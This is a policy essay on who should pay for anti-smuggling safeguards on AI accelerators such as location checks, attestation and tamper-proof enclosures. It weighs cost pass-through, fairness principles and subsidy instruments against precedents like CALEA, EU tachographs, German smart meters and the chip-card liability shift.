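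On this evidence, Nvidia should absorb the cost of a safeguard. It is currently absorbing other costs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the company is honouring agreed prices even though components and manufacturing now cost more. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72 per cent in the quarter ending in January 2027. It then plans to set new prices, which it expects to bring the margin back to 72–73 per cent.

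That apparently weak recovery could mean that buyers will pay the entire increase. At the middle of Nvidia's forecast, its costs rise from $25.20 to $28.50 for every $100 of sales. Adding exactly $3.30 to the price would produce a margin of 72.4 per cent, which is inside the range that Nvidia expects for next year. The range is also consistent with buyers paying much less of the increase, and Nvidia might have raised prices anyway because demand allowed it. Still, if demand far exceeds supply at today's prices, Nvidia could charge more, whereas the shortage model assumes that it already charges as much as buyers will pay. Nvidia would probably bear nearly all the cost of a $100 safeguard on chips that customers have already ordered. On later orders, buyers could pay anything from nothing to somewhat more than $100.

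RBB Economics finds that a firm typically passes on less of a cost to its customers when it alone faces that cost than when its whole industry does. Nvidia alone pays for Fleet Intelligence, but a legal duty on all exported accelerators would also raise its American rivals' costs, making it easier for Nvidia to raise prices.

Pass-through rates multiply along the supply chain. If Nvidia passes on 50 per cent of the $100 and the cloud operator passes on 80 per cent of that, the people who rent the chip pay $40, or about a tenth of a cent per hour over four years of continuous rental.

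A one-off cost, such as a $50 million redesign, does not make the next chip more expensive to produce, so it gives a profit-seeking firm no immediate reason to change its price. For Nvidia, $50 million would be about 0.5% of one quarter's operating expenses, which were $9.2 billion. RBB Economics acknowledges that firms sometimes pass on fixed costs, and a cost that kept rivals out of the market would eventually raise prices by reducing competition.

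### Who ought to pay

Incidence is a matter of prediction, and it leaves open who ought to pay. One answer is that the party that creates the risk should pay:

1. Smuggled accelerators endanger people who had no part in the sale.
2. A party that does not pay for the danger it creates has little reason to create less of it.
3. Therefore the party that creates the danger should pay for the safeguard.

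Smugglers are most directly responsible for the risk that chips will be smuggled, but they can't be billed. The chip designer is responsible in a weaker sense, because there would be no chips to smuggle without it, but the same is true of TSMC and the memory makers. Cloud operators differ too much for a uniform charge. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with about 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's count, on its list of restricted foreign companies in November 2026, but most operators keep their chips where they promised to. End users who rent computing power create no risk that the chips will be moved, although users in restricted countries create the separate risk of remote access.

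Under this principle, taxpayers also bear some of the cost, because the government decides which sales to allow. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, well above Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Had they arrived, government-approved sales would have been the main source of new American chips in China. The principle identifies several contributors but doesn't specify how to divide the cost among them.

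The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for a different approach, in which the cost falls on the "cheapest cost avoider":

1. The aim should be to minimise the harm from smuggling and the cost of preventing it, added together.
2. A party that has to bear the harm will prevent whatever it can prevent for less.
3. If somebody else bears it, that party must either prevent it at greater expense or pay the better-placed party to act, and such bargains take time and money.
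4. Therefore the cost should fall on the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply.

For anything in the firmware or silicon, that party is the designer, because its chips accept only firmware it has signed. The operator is better placed to install software, admit inspectors and check who its tenants are. An end user can do little about smuggling except identify itself honestly. The government can investigate shell companies and prosecute their owners more cheaply than any firm could. The principle therefore divides the work among these parties instead of making one of them pay for everything. Nvidia's rule for foreign neoclouds roughly follows this division, since Nvidia supplies the monitoring software and the neocloud runs it.

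Calabresi's argument is hard to apply in practice because the party with the lowest costs also knows the most about them and may exaggerate them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking duties "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is one politician's account, but Nvidia's later decision to require tracking software makes it credible.

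The second premise also requires more than having the designer pay for the safeguard. A designer that spends $100 per chip on a safeguard but loses nothing when it fails has no financial reason to make it work. Only a cost that depends on failure, such as liability, gives the designer that reason.

The remaining principle looks at who gains:

1. It is unfair to enjoy protection at somebody else's expense.
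2. Location checks and inspections mainly protect the public.
3. Therefore the public should pay for them through taxes.

Taxpayers are the natural group to pay for the safeguards, though American taxpayers would also be paying to protect people in allied countries. Companies benefit too, since designers can win access to new markets and end users can get better protection for their model weights. Lawful cloud operators benefit during a chip shortage because, as CNAS argues, every chip that reaches China is one fewer for American companies and their allies.

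A problem with this principle is that a subsidy may not benefit buyers. A subsidy is a tax in reverse, so during a shortage a payment of $100 per chip would leave the price unchanged and add $100 per chip to the profit of a company with a 74.8 per cent margin. Public money would do more if it paid for inspectors, or for a safeguard that the designer would otherwise leave out.

When the three principles disagree, Calabresi's is the best guide because it assigns tasks, and price changes don't affect who can carry them out. Nvidia will still hold the signing key, and the operator will still control the data centre. The other two principles try to make a particular party bear the cost, but later price changes can shift that cost to others. Lawmakers can therefore assign tasks with some confidence in the result, but they can be much less confident about who will end up paying.

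### Honest firms, foreign chips and small designers

Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that responsible American companies would bear the burden of compliance while smugglers found ways around it. Legitimate firms would have to buy unproven systems, interpret unclear rules and answer false alarms. Much of this is true, because honest firms cooperate with audits and so always bear most of the cost.

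However, a diverted chip often starts with a buyer that looked honest, and a safeguard built into the chip travels with it. Each honest owner who reports also leaves investigators with fewer unreported chips to examine. Hoefer's claim that tracking is "simply not feasible at scale" also dates from May 2025, before Nvidia had a service covering more than 100,000 GPUs.

False alarms are the more serious part of the complaint. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, points out in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. In both cases, chips would not respond to pings for innocent reasons. The House version of the Chip Security Act from March 2026 allows for other methods, including periodic audits at the owner's site, and leaves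 the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean "random", so an owner who expects a visit could move the evidence first. An unconnected site would need inspections at short notice, which burden its owner more than pings do.

The competitiveness objection is that foreign customers will buy from someone else. CSIS compares location checks to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan to give the government access to encryption keys in consumer devices. That plan led European and Asian firms to market alternatives. CSIS also cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered or withdrew from purchases of the F-35 fighter partly because they feared American control through its software.

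The industry seems more worried about losing buyers' trust than about price. CSIS says the technical cost is not its main concern, and a cost of $100 is 0.4 per cent of the price of a $25,000 chip. A buyer who suspects a hidden off-switch might go elsewhere whatever the chip's price. But refusing safeguards would not remove the suspicion. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, although no law required tracking at the time and Nvidia denied that backdoors existed.

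Customers also have few other suppliers to choose from. Huawei made roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and Transformer describes Chinese competitors as far behind in quality and scale. CSIS expects openings for European and Israeli designers, but they would need the same scarce production capacity, and CNAS reports that TSMC's most advanced lines have no free capacity until after 2028. While the shortage lasts, other customers will buy any chips that a worried buyer refuses.

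That reply will stop working once supply catches up with demand, because a lost customer will then mean a lost sale, and the large cloud companies that design their own accelerators will have more room to grow. In November, an analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against those companies' chips, and she avoided the question. Governments that want safeguards to survive a buyer's market have a few years to convince foreign customers that safeguarded chips contain only what their makers disclose.

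Small designers have a more concrete complaint, because they must spread fixed costs over fewer chips. CSIS puts the firmware for location checks at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer attributes the same server costs to IAPS, so IAPS's $1 million estimate for a whole scheme would require fewer or much cheaper servers. On CSIS's figures, the firmware and four years of servers would cost about $11 million to $51 million. A company that sold 2 million chips would pay $5.50 to $25.50 per chip, while one that sold 20,000 would pay $550 to $2,550, or up to a tenth of a $25,000 price. The smaller company could not pass much of this on to customers who could buy from Nvidia instead.

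But few designers are in that position. CSIS also estimates that a leading-edge AI chip costs more than $500 million to design. A company selling only 20,000 chips would have to recover at least $25,000 on each, which is the whole price, so it would fail with or without a safeguard. A more realistic designer would sell about 200,000 chips, roughly the scale of AMD's MI300X, and would pay $55 to $255 per chip for the safeguard, or at most about 1 per cent of the price.

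Most of that disadvantage comes from the servers, and that part disappears if designers share them, since a landmark can time a signed reply from any company's chip. Renting servers would reduce the cost further. Transformer notes that a demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud and needed no new machines. The House text also applies only to exported chips and calls for techniques that are already feasible when the law takes effect, so a small designer should not have to redesign its chips. A later rule that required a secure element or an enclosure would bring the disadvantage back, because each designer would have to fit the new part to its own chips.

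## Paying with public money

The case for subsidizing a safeguard such as a location check starts from its shared benefit. Economists call this protection a public good because protecting one person takes nothing away from another, and nobody can withhold the protection from people who refuse to contribute.

Private buyers will therefore pay too little. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 per chip and is worth $10 to the cloud company buying the chip and $300 to everyone else. The company won't pay $100 for it, so the chip ships without a safeguard whose benefits exceed its cost by $210. Under this argument, the state should pay the other $90, because the company would still pay $10.

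Companies clearly share the benefit of a location check with others, but whether they will underpay for a safeguard depends on its grade. Nvidia chose to develop its own lightest-grade safeguard, Fleet Intelligence, and now requires foreign neoclouds to use it, so it evidently found that grade worth having. It is hard to see a similar commercial reason for sealing accelerators in tamper-responding enclosures.

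The conclusion is the weak point, because a state that wants a safeguard can also order the designer to include it without paying for it. At Nvidia's margins, a $100 part would not stop the company from selling chips, and paying it as well would mostly add to its profit.

However, a law can only require safeguards that someone knows how to build. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research must begin before governments need the safeguards, because changes to AI hardware take so long to reach production. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that most of the ready ones only monitor chips or support paperwork-based enforcement. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are on-chip metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches, and these are still at the research stage. Even a very profitable company has little reason to work on them while no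 law requires them and no customer asks for them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that the main obstacle is adoption, not technical feasibility. This is true of location checks, which already work on some chips. But subsidizing adoption can't do much for enclosures until engineers work out how to cool the accelerators inside them.

### What a subsidy adds

Additionality is what a subsidy buys that would not have happened without it. If the state pays $100 per chip on 100,000 chips, it spends $10 million. If 90 per cent of those chips would have had the safeguard anyway, the money bought only 10,000 extra safeguarded chips, at a cost of:

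$100 ÷ 0.10 = $1,000 each

Chip factories show how low additionality can be. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises semiconductor plants in the United States. The Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* argues that companies would have built most of them without help. It cites Jack Salmon's finding that 65 per cent of the grant money he could trace went to projects announced before the law was signed. Construction spending on electronics factories had also risen from an annual rate of about $7 billion in early 2021 to $45 billion by the month of signing, though that figure includes battery plants.

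An early announcement is not conclusive, since a company can announce a plant while lobbying for a subsidy and shrink the plant if the lobbying fails. Cato responds that companies went ahead even though the tax credit excluded spending from before the law, which gave them a reason to wait. Cato wants the credit to expire, but its argument is good during a shortage, when chipmakers want to expand with or without a subsidy.

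By the same test, public money for location software on Nvidia's newest chips would add almost nothing. Paying Nvidia to extend attestation to its older Hopper chips would add more, and funding research on enclosures would probably add the most.

### Five ways to pay

| Instrument | Who applies | What the state pays | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | A company, university or laboratory | Some or all of a project's cost | In phases, as the work proceeds |
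| Tax credit | The owner of a qualifying investment | A fixed share of the investment | After the investment enters service |
| Condition on a factory subsidy | A chip manufacturer | Nothing beyond the subsidy | As the manufacturer meets its milestones |
| Procurement premium | A seller of certified chips | An extra amount per chip | On delivery |
| Advance purchase commitment | Any maker that meets the specification | A promised price for a promised quantity | Only once the product passes its tests |

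Grants suit prototypes because the developer needs money before it has anything to sell. The main American source is the CHIPS Research and Development Office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *CHIPS Research and Development Office Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) invites applications from American companies, nonprofits, universities and federal bodies. An applicant submits a short white paper and, if the office is interested, a detailed technical and cost proposal. The office then funds the first phase and decides whether to fund later phases based on results. Applicants do not have to share the cost.

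The eligible topics include measurement methods for security and supply-chain verification, and standards for provenance and security, so a safeguard project could qualify. But budgets should be at least $10 million, ten times what IAPS thinks an entire location scheme would cost. The office may also demand equity, royalties or patent licences, and a team that gives its design away has few of these to offer.

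The CHIPS Act's tax credit, known as Section 48D, is much larger. It gives back 35 per cent of the investment in a plant that mainly makes chips or chipmaking equipment, so a company that invests $10 billion gets $3.5 billion back. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take it in cash. In 2025, Congress raised the rate from 25 per cent for plants entering service from 2026. Construction must begin by 31 December 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*, a company can show that it has begun by starting significant physical work or by incurring at least 5 per cent of the total cost. It must then keep building, though Cato says the plant can open up to ten years later.

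According to Cato, official estimates put the credit's cost at more than $70 billion if it expires on schedule. Several bills would extend it. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a five-year extension on 19 November, which went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to 박's *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (2026). Congress Docket reports that a House bill would extend the credit to the end of 2031 and add materials used in chipmaking. The Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) suggests that an extension could be attached to the bill that must fund the government after 11 December, but that Democrats may prefer to wait until they control more of Congress.

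None of this money goes to the designer of a safeguard, because the credit pays for factories and equipment, and other companies make Nvidia's chips. The trade association SEMI has asked Congress to include chip design. If Congress agreed, a $50 million secure-element redesign would earn a $17.5 million credit at the present rate. Spending $50 million to make the chip faster would earn the same credit, unless the law limited it to security work.

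The government could instead make safeguards a condition of the money it gives chip factories. The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for these factories, and Commerce negotiates terms with each recipient and can change them later. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award* describes an amendment that redirected up to $955 million of an existing award to other technologies, while GlobalFoundries agreed to raise its investment in New York and Vermont to $5 billion. A similar amendment could require a foundry to protect secret keys during production and account for every accelerator die. But a foundry can't add a root of trust to another company's design, and the government loses leverage as it pays out the money.

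A procurement premium is the extra amount an agency pays for certified chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes requiring tamper protection and attestation in chips for high-security government work, as long as this does not seriously hamper the purchases. The premium per chip is high if the government has to cover the cost of a redesign alone and buys few chips. For example, a $50 million redesign spread over 10,000 chips would add $5,000 per chip, a fifth of a $25,000 price. The same paper suggests spreading the cost more widely by adding the requirement to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. A cloud company might then buy safeguarded chips for its other customers too, rather than run two kinds of data centre.

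*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes starting with pilots, subsidised by development banks or dedicated funds, in public health systems, farm advice services and schools. These would show that safeguarded chips work in ordinary use. They would reveal little about smuggling, because public bodies such as health ministries are unlikely to smuggle chips.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. Donors have used such promises to encourage vaccine development. Suppose the government commits to buying 10,000 certified enclosures, and that designing and certifying one costs $100 million. A company that is sure of success needs a premium of $10,000 per enclosure above the cost of making it. If it has a probability p of success, the premium it needs is:

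$100 million ÷ (p × 10,000)

At even odds, this comes to $20,000. The government would pay $200 million in premiums if the enclosure passed and nothing if it failed, for an average of $100 million. A grant for the whole design would also cost $100 million, but taxpayers would lose that money if the project failed. With premiums, the company carries the risk of failure and will want to be paid extra for it, and a small company may be unable to borrow enough to try.

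Both kinds of purchase require written pass criteria. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls the lack of standards a bottleneck and says that none yet exists for tamper protection suited to AI chips. Until one does, research grants are the only one of the five instruments that can do much for the strongest safeguards.

### Where the CHIPS research money went

Commerce has been spending its research fund quickly. In May 2026 it signed letters of intent worth $2.013 billion with quantum-computing companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Commerce Finalizes $100M CHIPS Award to Atom Computing* (2026). In June it awarded $500 million for AI-driven materials discovery, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ*. CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors* reports another $389 million in October for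 power electronics and critical materials.

NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, from July, covers letters totaling $874 million, mostly for optical links, memory and packaging. The closest thing to an accelerator safeguard is in the letter to OBSIDIA Semiconductors, which offers up to $34 million to develop systems that identify counterfeit and malicious components without damaging them and help trace where components came from.

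This could help a server maker that suspects somebody has swapped a part. It would not let a chip prove to a distant verifier what firmware it runs or where it is, or detect a genuine Nvidia chip that smugglers had moved unaltered. A letter of intent is not a final award. Even if OBSIDIA receives the full amount, it will have under 1 per cent of the roughly $3.8 billion in these four announcements, and none of the other projects is for attestation, location checks or tamper-responding enclosures on accelerators.

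### The wiretap fund

The United States has tried before to pay an industry to build in a security function. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required telephone companies to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. Companies had to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police, along with details such as the numbers dialled.

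Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse companies for modifying equipment in place by 1 January 1995. Companies generally had to pay to bring newer equipment into compliance, although the government could help if a company couldn't reasonably comply otherwise. Congress created the reimbursement fund in 1996 and had put in $499.6 million by 2001.

By March 1998, no telephone company had modified any equipment and the FBI, which ran the scheme, had paid nothing. The FBI then decided to buy the software directly from the makers of telephone switches, the machines that route calls. Each licence covered every telephone company using that maker's switches, old or new, and the FBI expected a volume discount. *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fund's final accounts.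 The FBI spent $451.7 million on licences and $7.5 million on activating and testing the software. Congress took back $40.3 million in 2007.

The discount may have been real, but the auditors could not say whether the price was reasonable because the makers refused to provide adequate cost data (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, 2004).

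More seriously, most of the software had not been activated. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) gives the FBI's estimate that, after more than ten years and $450 million, companies had activated it on only 10 to 20 per cent of landline switches. For mobile networks, the figures were about 50 per cent of older switches and 90 per cent of newer ones. The estimates are rough because companies were not required to report their progress.

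The auditors blamed a dispute over standards for most of the delay. The law let the industry write the technical standard, and the version it published in 1997 lacked nine functions that the police wanted. The Federal Communications Commission required six of them in 1999, the industry went to court, and the commission did not settle the matter until 2002. Meanwhile, it kept extending the deadlines, eventually to 2006 for some companies.

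The reimbursement rule gave companies reasons to delay. The law treated older equipment as compliant until the government agreed to pay for the changes, so a company that waited broke no law. Chan Robles' *28 C.F.R. Part 100* reproduces the regulation, which let a company recover its costs only if the government had agreed to pay before the company incurred them, so a company that went first risked not being reimbursed. Industry representatives also sued over what counted as equipment already "installed or deployed", and the dispute lasted until 2000, when they lost.

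Companies could also delay to bargain for more money, because the fund had no fixed price. Three companies' estimates for activating the software totaled more than the entire $500 million. Another proposal was for $170 million, which the FBI called completely unjustified. Yet in 2005 two companies settled for about $2,500 per switch. Five landline companies told the auditors that 2,511 of their older switches still did not comply. Fixing all of them at the settlement price would have cost about $6.3 million. The fund had enough money for that, since Congress later took back more than six times as much.

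The same five companies reported that all of their newer switches complied, but only 39 per cent of their older ones did. The software licences were free for both, so the difference suggests that requiring owners to comply, as with the newer switches, worked better than promising to pay them, as with the older ones. The evidence is not conclusive, because newer switches are probably easier to modify and the companies were reporting on themselves. According to FBI figures from two years earlier, only about half of newer landline switches nationwide had the software.

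The FBI also paid without testing. It gave Verizon and BellSouth a total of $4.5 million based on the companies' own certification that the switches worked, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General checked whether they did by asking the companies. In a separate FBI survey, telephone companies said that 1,530 of 3,858 switches could not produce a compliant wiretap. Of these, 1,210 had the software installed and switched on, but staff lacked training or had not made the function available to the police.

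The money was still going to landline equipment, although almost nine in ten wiretaps in 2006 were on mobile phones. The auditors urged the FBI to reconsider spending any more on landlines.

Accelerator owners might ask for the same bargain if a law covered chips they already have. The government could avoid CALEA's worst problems by setting one price per chip in advance and a deadline that applies whether or not the owner has claimed the payment. It could also make payment depend on results, because an accelerator with working attestation can send a remote server a new signed reply every day, and a reply would be missing if the operator were untrained. Nvidia's control of its firmware makes the job simpler than dealing with hundreds of telephone companies, but it also means the government can negotiate with only one seller.

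### Parts or shared goods

Public money can pay for the part in each chip or for shared resources that every designer can use. A subsidy of $100 per chip costs $200 million for 2 million chips, and the same again for the next 2 million. That $200 million would run a worldwide network of reference servers for 16 years at $12.5 million a year, the top of CSIS's range.

Open root-of-trust designs save money by letting companies share one design instead of each developing their own. Suppose five chip designers would each spend $50 million on a secure element, or $250 million together. If a public design cost $50 million and each company spent another $10 million fitting it to its chips, the total would be $100 million. Smaller companies would gain most, and Nvidia might ignore the public design because it already has its own. A flaw in the shared design would affect every company that used it,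 so some of the savings should go into testing.

Public research can lower the price of the part itself. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the SHIELD programme to make tiny chips that authenticate electronic components. A DARPA programme manager told AFCEA, a defence-electronics association, that a SHIELD chip cost less than a penny, while existing security devices started at 25 cents. A part that cheap would need no subsidy, although an accelerator's secure element must do more than identify a component.

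Test laboratories have the best claim on public money, because sellers have little reason to pay for tests. A company that developed a new test method would also share the benefit with competitors that had paid nothing. Telephone companies subject to CALEA complained that manufacturers supplied flawed software, which the companies had to fix at significant expense, and asked for a government facility to test it first. The FBI saw some merit in government-sponsored testing, but the law provided no money for it.

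Some public money goes to measurement that could help such laboratories. The CHIPS research programme lists supply-chain trust and assurance among its ten priorities, according to NIST, and a later NIST workshop discussed shared reference data for testing, attesting and certifying chips. EDFA (2025) reports that the programme was supporting 17 small businesses, whose subjects included component assurance and provenance. Six grants in NIST's *CHIPS R&D Office Awards* are each below $290,000 and pay for tools such as a thermal microscope and a high-speed camera, none of which is a chip safeguard. The Defense Department spends far more, with over $200 million for 26 microelectronics projects in 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive, but its programme is for chip technology in general.

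Philanthropy supports some of the research through salaries. Staff of two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, helped write O'Gara and colleagues' 2025 report. This support is hard to total because a researcher's time on one report rarely appears as a separate grant. The salaries also pay mostly for analysis. Building a prototype enclosure, or a laboratory for testing attacks on one, requires engineers, equipment and expensive accelerators to break.

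## Making makers, owners or users pay

A government that doesn't want to subsidise safeguards can make others pay for them. It can order owners to buy the equipment, cap what suppliers may charge for it, take a share of sales, or offer easier export licences to sellers that install it. An industry can also use its contracts to shift losses onto whoever lacks the equipment. Easier licences for safeguarded chips are still mostly proposals, but the other methods have been used.

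### A recorder in every lorry

European Union law normally limits lorry drivers to nine hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A haulage company that ignores the limits can deliver more with the same lorry and driver, so the EU requires a recorder, called a tachograph, in most lorries over 3.5 tonnes. New lorries have needed a digital one since May 2006.

The recorder is one of the closest analogues to a safeguarded accelerator. It sits in the owner's garage, and the owner may gain by falsifying the record and has plenty of time to take the recorder apart.

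The operator pays for the recorder and its fitting, which together cost very roughly €1,000, or about 1 per cent of the price of a €100,000 lorry. The operator also pays for an approved workshop to inspect it at least every two years. The EU has made some operators replace recorders that still worked. Companies that drive across borders had to fit a newer "smart" model in stages during 2024 and 2025, with no claim to reimbursement like the one American telephone companies had under CALEA.

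A sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted signals to the recorder in the cab, and each driver has a personal smart card. Before a national authority approves a model of recorder, the maker must obtain separate certificates for its functions, its security and its compatibility with other makers' equipment. For the security certificate, a laboratory tries to defeat the recorder's security under Common Criteria, an international method for testing security products. The maker pays for these tests and recovers the cost in the recorder's price.

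Some operators still cheated by placing a magnet on the sensor, which could make a moving lorry look parked. The EU responded by requiring a second, independent source of motion data, and the smart models also log satellite positions. Police can read part of the record by short-range radio as a lorry drives past, which helps them choose lorries to stop.

Certifying the design was therefore not enough to stop a determined owner from tampering. Workshops still have to check each unit and its seals, and police still have to look for tampering. On an accelerator, attestation could do part of the workshop's job daily instead of every two years. Police checks are harder to replace, because a lorry has to use public roads to earn money, while a smuggled accelerator can run for years in a closed building in a country that won't admit American inspectors.

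### A price ceiling on German meters

In Germany, a smart meter gateway is a box that connects a building's electricity meter, and sometimes its car charger or heat pump, to the companies that run the grid. An attacker who controlled enough gateways could switch devices on and off together and disturb the grid. Most of the benefit of a secure gateway therefore goes to other people, so a household has little reason to pay extra for one.

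A 2016 law gave local metering companies the job of installing the gateways and capped what they could charge. The annual cap was €100 for a household using 6,000 to 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. A 2023 law split that sum, with the household paying €20 and the network operator €80. The network operator recovers its share through network charges, which spreads the cost over all electricity customers. Metering companies complained that the caps did not cover their costs, and in 2025 parliament raised the household's share to €40.

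The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certifies the gateways, again under Common Criteria. It also sets rules for secure delivery, so that nobody can swap or alter a gateway between the factory and the cellar. Compulsory installation could begin only when three independent makers had certified models. The government had hoped to start in 2017, but the first certificate came in December 2018 and the third a year later. BSI started the compulsory rollout in early 2020. In March 2021 a court in Münster provisionally suspended BSI's decision because the certified devices did not meet all the legal requirements, and parliament had to change the law. The 2023 law dropped the three-maker condition.

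A ceiling makes sense where customers can't choose their supplier. Only Nvidia can sign firmware for its chips, so if a law made attestation compulsory, Nvidia could charge a great deal for it. But the ceiling is hard to set. A charge of $10 per chip per year would raise $20 million on 2 million chips, which is more than CSIS's highest estimate of the annual cost of a worldwide server network, $12.5 million. On 200,000 chips it would raise $2 million, which is below CSIS's lowest estimate. A single ceiling would cover Nvidia's server costs but not a smaller designer's, unless the designers shared the servers.

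The three-maker condition would be a bad rule to copy. It protected metering companies from depending on a single supplier, but it also let the third-fastest maker set the date for the whole country. Nvidia sells about half the chips in its market, and under such a rule its rivals' delays would postpone its duty. Starting each designer's duty when its own product passes would be no better, because a designer could delay the duty by delaying the test. A fixed date for everyone avoids both problems if the laboratories have room to test every design before that date.

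### Fraud losses and chip cards

American payment cards long relied on a magnetic stripe, which a thief can copy onto a blank card. A chip card contains a secure element that computes a new code for each payment, so a copied code can't be reused. The random number in attestation prevents replay in the same way.

Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card normally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop. Shops had little reason to buy chip terminals, and banks had little reason to issue chip cards that few shops could read. Visa, Mastercard and the other big card networks then changed their rules. If a thief copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a shop without a chip terminal, the loss now fell on the shop's bank, which usually passed it to the shop. The issuing bank still paid if the card had no chip or the shop had a chip terminal.

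Nobody had to buy the new terminals or cards, and no public fund helped those who did. Shops paid for the terminals, typically several hundred dollars each before software and installation, and banks paid a few dollars for each card. EMVCo, a company that the card networks own, approved the terminals' hardware and payment software. A separate industry council set the security tests for PIN pads, which must erase their cryptographic keys if someone opens them. Each shop's complete system then had to pass further tests with its payment processor.

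Those final tests became a bottleneck. Some shops had bought terminals but couldn't switch on the chip readers until the whole system passed certification, and they bore the fraud losses while they waited. Small retailers sued the networks over this in 2016. The networks gave petrol stations longer, because replacing the card readers in fuel pumps is expensive, and eventually moved the stations' date from 2017 to 2021.

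Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by about three-quarters in three years at shops that had upgraded to chip terminals. The figure covers only shops that chose to upgrade, and thieves also moved to online payments, where the chip gives no protection. Even so, the liability shift got millions of terminals replaced without shop inspections.

It could do so because every fraud appeared as a dollar amount on somebody's statement, and contracts already connected the bank, the network and the shop. Some accelerator risks are similar. If model weights are stolen from a rented machine, the developer knows what it has lost and whom to ask for compensation. When renting the machine, it could insist on a contract that makes the cloud operator pay for stolen weights if the operator did not offer attestation.

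### A share of sales to China

The two charges the US government attached to chip sales in China show how much money a fee can raise, although neither was designed to pay for safeguards.

In August 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with export rules. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down to 15. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) found it unclear what authority the deal rested on and whether the payment was a tax.

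There was serious doubt about whether the US plan to take 15% of Nvidia's China sales was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging fees for licence applications. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, said he would seek answers about the legal basis (Fortune, 2025). Later that month, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had stated an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia said it owed nothing until it saw "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. It also warned shareholders that such a demand could lead to litigation. Without a regulation, no rule set out when Nvidia should pay or what the government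 would do with the money.

The 25 per cent charge of January 2026 has a firmer legal basis because it is an import duty. The proclamation that imposed it, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and public bodies are exempt.

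An import duty would not normally apply to chips shipped from Taiwan to China. But a companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of H200-class chips to China, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tests each shipment before export. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that the chips must therefore enter the country and incur the duty. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out.

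Nvidia or its Chinese customers would bear the cost, in proportions that depend on the market. On a $25,000 chip the duty is $6,250, more than twice the $2,305 per chip that the enclosure grade cost in the earlier example. If all of the nearly 880,000 chips approved by May 2026 had entered the United States at that price, the duty would have raised about $5.5 billion, or 440 times the annual cost of running CSIS's most expensive server network. The money goes to the Treasury, and the proclamation reserves none of it for safeguards. Its stated aims are to encourage domestic chip production and reduce reliance on imports.

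Sales to China also proved unreliable. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia, with its H200 shipments halted, has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Location servers need money every year, so a fee on sales that one government can forbid and another can discourage is a poor way to fund them. A small charge on all accelerators would provide steadier funding.

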